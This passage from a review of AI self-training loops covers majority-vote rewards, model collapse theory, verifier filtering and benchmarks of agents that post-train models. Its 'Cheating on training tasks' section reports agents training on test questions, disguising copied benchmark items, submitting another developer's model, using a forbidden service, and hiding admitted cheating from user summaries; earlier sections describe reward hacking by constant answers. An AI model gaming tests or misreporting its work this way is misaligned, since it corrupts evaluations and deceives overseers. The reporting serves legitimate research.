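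The clearest failures come from longer training on majority votes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on existing mathematics problems without their answers. At every training step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a solution earned a reward if its answer matched the most common one for that problem. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with rewards based on the correct answers.

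On two of three problem sets, training on the votes worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, the model improved just as quickly at first and roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on separate tests. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually produced, and then collapsed. The model trained on correct answers continued to improve gradually. Training on the votes for more than two passes through one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

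The reward rose suddenly just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This strategy earns the highest possible reward because the model's answers always agree with one another.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. On a problem about a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sugar were needed, then gave its final answer as 0. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its attempts at each problem agreed, so both answers earned the full reward.

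A milder version of the problem is present from the start. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The vote will usually reward the wrong answer, making it more common and the next vote more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training of this kind drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards one. This improves accuracy on questions where that answer is right and reduces it on the rest.

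He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better engineering could prevent the collapse. They compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, tuning each one separately on a small Qwen3 model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. One confidence reward led to very short answers, and two others led to repetitive text. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

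Some remedies work, but with drawbacks. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking progress against known answers to 1% of the problems, which brings back a small number of outside labels. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the data and gave results comparable to training with correct answers on the full set. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has a model vote on both the original question and a rephrased version. Voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models where ordinary majority voting failed.

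Another of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies was to have the original model label all the problems once and never update the labels. Training was more stable, and performance was about as good as with labels from the improving model. This counts against the idea of a data loop, because if the model had become a usefully better labeller as it improved, updated labels should have led to better performance.

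Small datasets also appear to be safe. He and colleagues found no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. In one run on 32 problems, almost all the majority answers were wrong, yet the model still improved on separate mathematics tests, so correct labels can't explain the gain. The training may have made the model give its most common answer more often, which helps on any problem where that answer is already right.

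Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from later training with correct answers. The majority-vote reward can therefore help in choosing a model to train, even if it is a poor way to train one. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

### Using feedback from outside the model

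A model's checks of its own answers can be more reliable on tasks where checking is much easier than solving. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation–verification gap. He et al. used a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. The model tried to solve puzzles and then judged its own solutions, without access to correct labels.

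The model's judgements became less accurate around step 200, apparently because it had learned to produce wrong answers that passed its own checks. The judgements then recovered, and accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. This is encouraging for self-labelling, though simple arithmetic is close to a best case for a model checking its own answers.

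*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which makes fuller use of outside feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each attempt one score. If a program crashes, the score shows that the attempt failed but not which line caused the problem. SDPO also uses the error message. Researchers have since used the method as a human result for AI agents to match.

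The model first attempts the task without help. The same model is then given the feedback in its prompt and assigns new probabilities to the tokens of its original attempt. With the error message in the prompt, a faulty line will usually become less probable and a correction more probable. Training moves the probabilities the model assigns without the feedback towards the revised ones. *MulFeRL* (2026), another paper on learning from written feedback, explains that this gives guidance on every token without a separate reward model or a second attempt.

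The teacher here is the model itself with extra information. In the version that *MulFeRL* tested, the teacher's parameters also follow the student's, so the teacher gradually improves as the student does. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports that the teacher improves during training and that stronger models benefit more from SDPO. A data loop needs both properties. But SDPO also depends on the environment for new information, and the teacher provides no further training signal once the feedback stops revealing mistakes.

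### New abilities or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces. It may therefore make good answers more common without teaching the model to solve problems it could not already solve. Yue and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 after giving models many attempts at each problem. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. If this holds generally, self-training would level off once a model could reliably do what it had previously done only occasionally.

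The evidence from self-made labels largely supports the objection. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, with the model's own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the model's usual answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some published gains may not reflect better reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lists spurious rewards and test questions leaking into training data among the possible causes. Most of these experiments used Qwen models, and the gains on Llama models were often smaller.

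The objection is less convincing when an outside verifier supplies the labels. A model can learn from a test result that an unusual answer was right, which it could not learn from its own confidence. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and became stronger than any human player, so reinforcement learning can produce new ability when the verifier is perfect and the program explores enough. Language models explore much less freely, because a model that never finds a correct answer gets no useful signal from a pass-or-fail reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* therefore treats this as a limit that broader exploration might remove. Proposing easier problems first and learning from error messages can both help a model get past this limit.

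Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability in practice, even when the model could already perform every step of a task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time.

Improved reliability could also help the next generation of models. If a new base model learns from its predecessor's best solutions, answers that were rare become common, and reinforcement learning can start its search from there. It is still unknown whether repeating this would keep enabling the model to solve harder problems. The experiments with majority votes give little reason to expect that it would, but those with program verifiers don't rule it out.

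### Gains by cycle

Only *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and *R-Zero* allow a direct comparison between successive rounds. The scores below come from different tests, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared across rows.

| Experiment | Cycles | Gain in points | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | 2 self-labelled rounds | 5.4, then 5.1 | The model's own grades |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Llama 3 8B | Repeated rounds | 16.5 in total | The model's grades, which it also judges |
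| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2-7B | Repeated rounds | 3.6 in total | The model's own reviews and preferences |
| *Self-Adapting Language Models* | Repeated rounds | 13.5 in total | Questions with known answers |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Continuous, more than 200 steps | 10.2 in total | Python |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 4 rounds | 5.5, 0.4, 0.7, then a loss of 2.6 | Majority vote |
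| *R-Zero*, Qwen3 8B | 3 rounds | 4.2, 0.5, 0.9 | Majority vote |
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO | Continuous, peak at 400 to 600 steps | Accuracy roughly doubled, then collapsed | Majority vote |

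## Theory of when self-made labels can improve a model

Most models that trained on their own majority votes improved before they declined, even without being given correct answers. Information theory seems to rule out such improvement. Under the data processing inequality, no computation on a set of data can increase the information the data contains about its source. If *X* is the truth about a task and *Z* is what a model has learned about it, a successor trained only on the model's output can contain at most as much information about *X* as *Z* does. Random sampling adds none, because the randomness is independent of *X*.

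*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) calls such a loop "information-closed" and expects it to degrade, because sampling and training errors lose a little information each round. But the inequality limits information, not accuracy. The clues in a Sudoku determine its solution, so solving it adds no information in this technical sense, yet the solver can now fill in the grid. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see the solution at once. A language model spends limited computation on each answer, so it can contain knowledge that its answers rarely reflect. Self-training may make its answers reflect more of that knowledge.

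### The generation–verification gap

One way for a model to learn from its own labels is to check its own answers and train on those that pass. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this checking could help, before any training takes place.

Suppose a model *f* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *f*(*y*|*x*). Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the answer's true quality, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *J*(*f*) be the model's average quality. A verifier *g*, which may be the same model, gives each answer a weight *w*(*x*, *y*), such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities for each question again add up to one, gives a filtered model *f*′. The generation–verification gap is

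gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*′) − *J*(*f*).

For a single question, the gap equals the covariance of weight and quality divided by the average weight, so it is positive exactly when better answers tend to get higher weights. A verifier can therefore make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as it passes right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

Self-improvement also requires the model's answers to a question to vary in quality, because otherwise there is nothing to select. The trained model must then reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. Its improvement is at least the gap minus any loss from imperfect reproduction.

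Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models, sampling 128 answers to each question and having the model check each one. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one. For larger models, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute, but only under some ways of prompting for a check.

A model may have no gap even on a task that is easy to check in principle. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 was 8.8% accurate and had a gap of 17 points, so filtering roughly tripled its accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter version had no gap, probably because it couldn't reason well enough to check a grid. On trivia questions, even the largest version had a gap below one point, since a model that never learned who wrote a book can't check the answer either.

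The gap widened with a stronger verifier and narrowed with a stronger writer, whose remaining mistakes were harder to detect. In repeated self-training on school mathematics, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The chance of finding a right answer among many attempts also fell, so training had removed some rare correct answers. These models date from 2024 or earlier and could write at most 512 tokens, which left little room for careful checking. Current models may have much larger gaps, but the gaps will last only if the models' judging improves at least as fast as their writing.

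### Sharpening and its ceiling

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose that self-training guided only by the model's own judgement moves probability onto the answers the model already rates most highly, a process they call sharpening. The rating could come from a judging prompt or a majority vote, but their theory uses the simplest option, the probability that the model assigns to the whole response.

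A model needs training to give its own most probable response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time, and the most likely continuation has a probability of 30% after A and 90% after B. The most probable response beginning with A then has a probability of 18%, compared with 36% for the most probable one beginning with B. A model that always picks the more likely next token will start with A and miss its most probable response. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but no known method can efficiently find the most probable one in every case.

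Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the most probable one. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose in relative terms by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics. These gains are somewhat overstated because they come from the best checkpoint in each run.

The method works only if the favoured response appears among the samples. If its probability is one in a thousand, the model will need about a thousand attempts. Huang and colleagues prove that methods which only sample and score responses can't, in general, avoid needing this many attempts, although deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number for some kinds of model.

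Sharpening also has a limit. As with majority votes, the target is the response that the original model rates most highly, whether or not it is right. If that response is right on 70% of questions, sharpening can raise accuracy to at most 70%. Another round has the same target, so it adds little. The limit would rise only if training also improved the ratings. The model's judging did improve slightly in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, but the sharpening theory assumes fixed ratings, so we can't use it to predict how far judging would improve.

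Even at its best, sharpening can leave a model well short of what it could learn from a better judge. In Huang and colleagues' tests, 50 attempts almost always included a right answer, though some tasks were yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, where 50 random guesses would do the same.

### A worked example of filtering

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a set of problems and gets 400 right. Its verifier passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. That leaves 360 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so 75% of the kept answers are right. If training on these answers raises the model's accuracy to 75%, its next 1,000 attempts include 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. The verifier passes 675 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones, so 93% of the kept answers are now right.

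Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the ratio rises from 2:3 to 3:1, then to 13.5:1 and about 61:1. A verifier that misses one mistake in five can therefore bring the model to nearly perfect accuracy, but only under generous assumptions.

The argument assumes that training makes the model exactly as accurate on new problems as the data it trained on, and that the new problems are no harder than the old ones. The model must also be right some of the time on every problem. Suppose it always solves 400 of 1,000 problems and never solves the other 600. The filter could still produce data that are 75% right by discarding most of the hard problems, but the model would have no right answers to learn from for any of the 600 it can't solve.

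The least realistic assumption is that the verifier's pass rates stay the same. The mistakes in the second round come from a model trained on the mistakes the verifier passed in the first. Suppose the verifier always passes one particular fifth of the original mistakes and always rejects the rest. After one round, every remaining mistake is the kind it passes. If it also continues to reject a tenth of the right answers, accuracy starts to fall.

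| Verifier | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of right and 20% of wrong answers every time | 40% | 75% | 93% | 98% |
| Starts with the same rates but always misses the same mistakes | 40% | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| Passes right and wrong answers equally often | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Filtering therefore never removes errors that the model and verifier share, however many rounds follow. The risk is greater when one model both generates and verifies answers, since a misconception that produces a wrong answer may also lead the model to accept it.

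Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar rule for reinforcement learning. They subtract the verifier's pass rate on wrong answers from its pass rate on right ones, which gives 0.7 in the example above. If the difference is positive, training eliminates wrong answers. If it is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as the difference stays positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. The researchers artificially corrupted the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, and they found the predicted reversal. In their theory, too, the model must sometimes succeed in order to improve.

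Real test suites tend to miss particular bugs, unlike artificial errors, which fall at random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models using real suites that passed some faulty programs. As Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, training did not amplify these false passes. But their share of the model's output declined in only one family. In the other two it stayed flat, even in a follow-up run twice as long. This is consistent with errors that the verifier can never catch, although the share might also be declining too slowly to show in these runs.

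### Model collapse

Repeated training on unfiltered model output can lead to model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. Rare material disappears first. Later the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

Chance alone can start this process. Suppose a phrase accounts for one item in 1,000, and a model that has learned this perfectly generates 1,000 items for its successor. The phrase has a 37% chance of never appearing, in which case neither the successor nor any later generation can learn it. Common phrases are much less likely to vanish, so rare ones tend to disappear first. For simple statistical models with samples of a fixed size, Shumailov and colleagues prove that all variety eventually disappears. Real models add other errors, because they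 may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best fit.

To test this on a language model, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then read each 64-token passage and predicted the next 64 tokens, and these predictions became a dataset of the same size for training the next generation. When they kept none of the original text, later generations became worse at predicting real text and made errors that the first model would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly. The experiment is a fair warning about indiscriminate reuse, but no verifier selected the data, so it doesn't test the loops that developers are trying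 to build.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replace the old. Developers usually keep their old data and add to them. The difference is easiest to see in linear regression, where the researchers could calculate the error exactly. If the first model has error *E*, then after *n* rounds the error is

- *nE* if each synthetic dataset replaces the last
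- *E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if the synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by ten and accumulation by only 1.55. Accumulation limits the error because the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total, so their noise contributes 1/*i*² to the squared error.

The researchers found the same contrast in small language models trained on simple children's stories. Test error rose each round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. Under replacement, larger synthetic datasets slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, so the benefit of accumulation did not come only from having more data. Image models still got worse with accumulated data, though much more slowly than under replacement. *Universality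 of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes that developers don't need to tell real data from synthetic to get this protection, as long as they keep using all of the data.

Although the error is bounded, every later generation in the regression model is worse than the first. Accumulation may keep a web polluted with model-generated text usable for training, but it does not give a data loop a way to improve the model.

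Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a less reassuring result by fixing the synthetic share of the data and letting the total grow. In their simplest case, the test error is approximately

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where σ² is the noise in the labels, *d* the number of input variables, *n* the number of examples, *p* the synthetic share and *c*² the mismatch between synthetic and real data. More data shrink the first term but not the second. Even a 1% share of synthetic data therefore creates a floor that no amount of further data at the same proportions can remove. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor but doesn't eliminate it.

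"Strong" refers to the floor's persistence, not its height. When 1% of the data are synthetic, the floor is only *c*²/10,000, compared with *c*²/4 when half are. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Synthetic text slowed the gains from additional training data. They expected a plateau to follow but did not observe one.

The two papers appear to disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing from round to round, while Dohmatob and colleagues also count error that stays above a floor. Their synthetic data differ too. In the first paper, the errors come from random noise and shrink with larger samples, while in the second, the synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule, which larger samples don't correct. *Position* (2025), a critique of research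 on the subject, finds that some papers switch definitions partway through, and *Context Collapse* (2026) credits it with identifying eight definitions. Averages can also mislead. In an example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), diversity vanishes with probability one in a single chain of models, and a developer can afford to train only one chain.

Later work has settled one part of the dispute by showing that synthetic data do not cause collapse by themselves. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model trained entirely on synthetic data avoids collapse if all its training data trace back to stable sources. Contamination from an unstable source spreads to the models downstream. Distillation from a fixed teacher is therefore much safer than a chain in which each model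 learns only from the one before it.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) returned to linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* and added an imperfect verifier. They prove that repeated filtering draws the model towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. With an unbiased verifier, the model converges on the truth. With a slightly biased one, it improves at first because filtering removes noise, then levels off or gets worse as the bias begins to dominate. A strongly biased verifier leaves the model worse than it started. Stricter filtering speeds up convergence but does not change the end point.

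Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it over 40 rounds on the tenth of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. Its score on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. However, the verifier had itself learned from 60,000 real digits. Verifiers trained on fewer digits produced smaller gains, an early plateau or a decline.

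It remains uncertain how much a small, persistent mismatch matters for frontier models. The language models in the collapse experiments above had at most about 200 million parameters, and Dohmatob and colleagues' theory predicts that larger models can degrade more or less than smaller ones, depending on how much data they have.

### Sources of outside information

The digit generator improved by learning indirectly from the verifier's 60,000 images. Li and colleagues express the general limit as

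*I*(*X*; *Z*_next) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*),

where *I* measures information, *S* is an outside signal and *Z*_next is the next model. The last term is what the signal reveals about the task beyond what the model already knows. It is an upper limit, so a useful signal makes progress possible without guaranteeing it.

The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe a judge that inferred its own criteria for a good reply and trained repeatedly on its earlier verdicts. The judge became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies had not changed. Its individual critiques still looked reasonable, so the drift would have been hard to notice from inside the loop. Li and colleagues give no figures for this experiment, but it illustrates why developers often keep a judge or rubric fixed while the main model trains.

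Programs and proof checkers mostly contribute reliable computation. The result of running a program follows from its code, so an observer with unlimited computing power could predict it. A language model often can't, so the result is new to it. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In the filtering example, such a checker would reduce the pass rate for wrong answers almost to zero, and one round would leave hardly any errors in the kept data. Such loops need no new observations of the world, provided the model can keep finding problems that it sometimes solves.

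Experiments add facts that the model could not have worked out from its existing data. For example, timing code on a real chip shows whether a change meant to speed it up works. Users can provide similar evidence by reporting that a repair failed or correcting a mistaken assumption about what they wanted. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine interactions with people to become more valuable as generated text spreads online. Such records are slower to collect than test results, and a user's approval is weak evidence when the user can't check the answer.

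Mathematics and code are easier than tasks judged by taste because their verifiers need few resources, are stable and depend little on the model's own judgment. Verifiers for code are less reliable than those for mathematics, however. Rad and colleagues point out that a short mathematical answer can be compared with a fixed key, whereas test suites cover only some of the ways a program can fail. As problems get harder and models write more of the tests, passing them may be little evidence that a program is correct.

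Tasks judged by taste depend on people, reward models or rubrics for grading. A reward model may share blind spots with the model it grades, as in the second row of the table above. A fixed rubric prevents drift, but if Yi and colleagues' regression result carries over, repeated training will converge on the rubric rather than on what its author intended.

Technical work also has qualities that automatic checks can't measure well. A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving, and a test suite usually reveals little about whether other programmers can maintain the code. Li and colleagues argue that training settles on whatever pattern most efficiently earns the reward. That pattern may be sound reasoning, which can transfer to other subjects, or a shortcut, which results in reward hacking.

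The natural way to verify a proposed change to training is to do a training run. A model that proposes a new data mixture may be unable to predict reliably whether it will work, but a developer can train another model on the mixture and measure the result. That measurement provides information from outside the proposing model, though it takes far more computation than checking a proof. An agent could therefore make progress on choosing data or adjusting a training recipe even if it were a poor judge of its own writing.

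## Tests of agents that curate data and run post-training

In 2026 several research groups gave an AI agent a language model and some computing time to improve the model on its own. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools for searching the web, writing code, starting training runs and reading the results. The trained model's test scores serve as the verifier. The best agents can now take a small model more than halfway from its untrained score to that of the version its developer released. They are worse at building on an early success. No agent in these tests trained its own successor.

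### PostTrainBench

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents the whole job of post-training four base models, which had only been pretrained: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each of the 28 tasks paired one model with one of seven benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), short Python functions (HumanEval), correct calls to software functions (BFCL), creative writing (ArenaHard) and medical conversations (HealthBench).

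For each task the agent had ten hours, an internet connection and one Nvidia H100 chip. It received no training data, code or settings, and it could use any method. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the evaluation code and submitting a different model. A language model then checked the agent's code and data for violations, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

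In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to teach Gemma-3-4B to program. The agent found a public set of programming exercises and filtered out any that resembled the test. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing configuration file and reached 28.7% on HumanEval. It used the remaining time to train again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%, up from zero. The model fees were $4.62.

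Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort on the data and settings. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and with simple checks of the final answer as the reward.

Scores have risen quickly. The table covers one developer's models, and its last column shows how much of the gap between the base models and their developers' own post-trained versions the agent closed. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which come from version 1.1 of the benchmark. The benchmark's team strengthened its defences against cheating in that version, so these figures are only roughly comparable with earlier scores.

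| Agent's model | Average score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | 60% |
| None (developers' post-trained models) | 51.1% | 100% |

The early gains are easier to achieve than they look. Base models often get an answer right but give it in the wrong format, which is why they score below random guessing on GPQA. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the base models averaged 18.1%. Models trained by Opus 4.6 averaged five points more, and the whole lead came from the function-calling benchmark, BFCL. The agent raised the average there from 1.5% to 75.9%, while examples in the prompt hardly helped. On the other six benchmarks combined, prompting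 did slightly better than the agent's ten hours of training.

Rank and colleagues expected that teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers would be enough to reach scores of around 30%. They thought much higher scores would probably require reinforcement learning, distillation or new methods. If they were right, the best agents have only recently reached scores that require more than competent routine work.

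Agents have already beaten the developers on a few individual benchmarks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. It did this in ten hours on one chip, while official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent only had to raise the score on one benchmark and faced no penalty for making the model worse at everything else.

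Some of the recent progress also comes from distillation from larger models, which the benchmark's rules allow if the agent runs the larger model on its own chip. Gao and colleagues ran several agents themselves, on a less powerful chip and with some datasets downloaded in advance. The highest scorer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 36.4%, used a larger teacher in ten of its runs, mostly for medical conversations and creative writing. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which scored 26.2% and 27.8%, never did. Distillation is a sensible choice when an agent has only ten hours, but a frontier developer has no larger model to distill from.

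OpenAI uses a shorter version of the test, with twelve tasks and five hours for each, to assess how well its models could improve AI systems. Its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, chose data and ran experiments better than GPT-5.5. But the GPT-5.6 models often relied on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably design a full recipe for different models and goals.

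### Cheating on training tasks

A small model can score highly by learning the test questions, and some agents trained theirs this way. When Rank and colleagues extended their evaluation to more agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of contaminated training data across five of them. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 put HumanEval problems in its training script and presented them as synthetic examples. In one run it also renamed the functions, which disguised the copying. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's post-trained version instead.

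In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules barred it from generating data with OpenAI's paid service. It used the service anyway several hours later, after producing several failed models. The researchers suspect that the rule was no longer in the text available to the model. Other violations look more like carelessness. For example, the BFCL test questions are in a public file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often did not identify them as test questions.

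Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues think this suggests that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But the evidence for a general trend is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

The problem persists in later models. AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's system card, the model often wrote in its reasoning that its strategy was cheating, then played this down or left it out when summarising the work for the user.

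This kind of cheating is especially dangerous in a feedback loop because scores guide each round. If a developer accepts a model that has memorised a test, the next round starts with a model that is no better than before and a test that can no longer detect improvement. The loop could then stop improving the model while scores kept rising.

### Choosing data from a fixed pool

PostTrainBench tests many skills at once, so a good score may reflect better debugging rather than better judgement about data. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the choice of data with a test called Curation-Bench. The test fixes the starting model, the training recipe and the evaluation, and lets the agent change only its data policy, the code that decides which examples go into training.

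In the main experiment, the agent chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The agent could inspect the pool, write a selection script, submit the result for training and see the scores on eight benchmarks. It then revised the script and tried again, ten times in all. An automatic check rejected any dataset that overlapped with the test questions.

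The model averaged 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Ten random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, and the best reached 32.5. Two published selection methods designed by people, ICONS and ARDS, reached 33.3 and 33.2. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7 over three sessions, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, averaged 33.3. Agents with no special preparation for the task therefore matched strong human-designed methods within ten attempts.

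Each agent's result is the best of ten attempts, so it should be compared with the best random selection, not the average one. Luck alone could account for a score of about 32.5, which leaves Claude Code with an advantage of 1.2 points. Some of that advantage may not carry over to other tests, because the agents saw their scores on the same eight benchmarks that decided the final result.

The agents reached these results mostly by adjusting one idea. In a typical Claude Code session, the first policy balanced the sources in the pool and scored 33.1. Eight of the nine later attempts only changed the details, such as adding more images containing text or fewer everyday scenes, and the best reached 33.7. Kang and colleagues used a language model to label each attempt. It classified only 27% as trying a new type of policy and 47% as shallow adjustments with little reasoning behind them.

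Giving the agent a list of other strategies, or summaries of research papers, made its plans more varied but barely affected the results. The researchers then required every attempt after the first to adapt a specific published method and turn it into working code. New types of policy rose to 67% of attempts, and the shallow adjustments disappeared. In the best session, the agent selected examples on which the model made large errors, since the model could learn the most from them, then removed the ones with the very largest errors, which were probably bad data. This policy scored 34.9, more than ICONS achieved with ten times as many examples.

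The average improved much less, from 33.7 to 34.0, and results varied widely between sessions. Requiring the agent to cite evidence and state a hypothesis before each attempt produced better-argued plans but worse models, averaging 32.9. Forcing an agent to explore seems to raise the chance of an unusually good result without making good results reliable. A developer who can run many attempts may accept this, because only the best policy needs to go into the final model.

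Average scores also kept rising as the researchers lengthened the search from 10 to 50 attempts, with no clear plateau. In a separate experiment, the agent had another model rewrite the chosen examples. With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 rewriting them, the score reached 34.1 after 10 attempts and 34.7 after 20. With the smaller Gemma 3, it reached only 33.6 after 25, so much of the benefit depended on which model did the rewriting.

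Curation-Bench also includes a small test of pretraining, in which the agent filtered pairs of images and captions for CLIP, a model that learns to match the two. Claude Code scored 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the best existing filter and 0.134 for the unfiltered data. The relative gain was larger than in the main experiment, but the scale was far below that of any commercial model.

### Writing new data

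In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents create training data instead of limiting them to examples that people or other models had already written. The model to be trained was the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, several times larger than the models in the other tests. Each agent received a description of a benchmark, some public examples or code repositories, 16 hours and $500 of training. It could write tasks, build environments for them and decide how to verify the answers. A fixed service trained the model on the resulting data and returned its scores and records of its failures. Every attempt started from the same base model.

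Four agents worked on six benchmarks covering software repair, command-line work, science and mathematics. In 58% of the 24 agent-benchmark pairs, a later attempt beat the first valid one. This is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds, because an agent that ignored its feedback could also improve on its first attempt by chance. If each attempt were equally likely to score highest, that would happen half the time with one more attempt and two-thirds of the time with two more.

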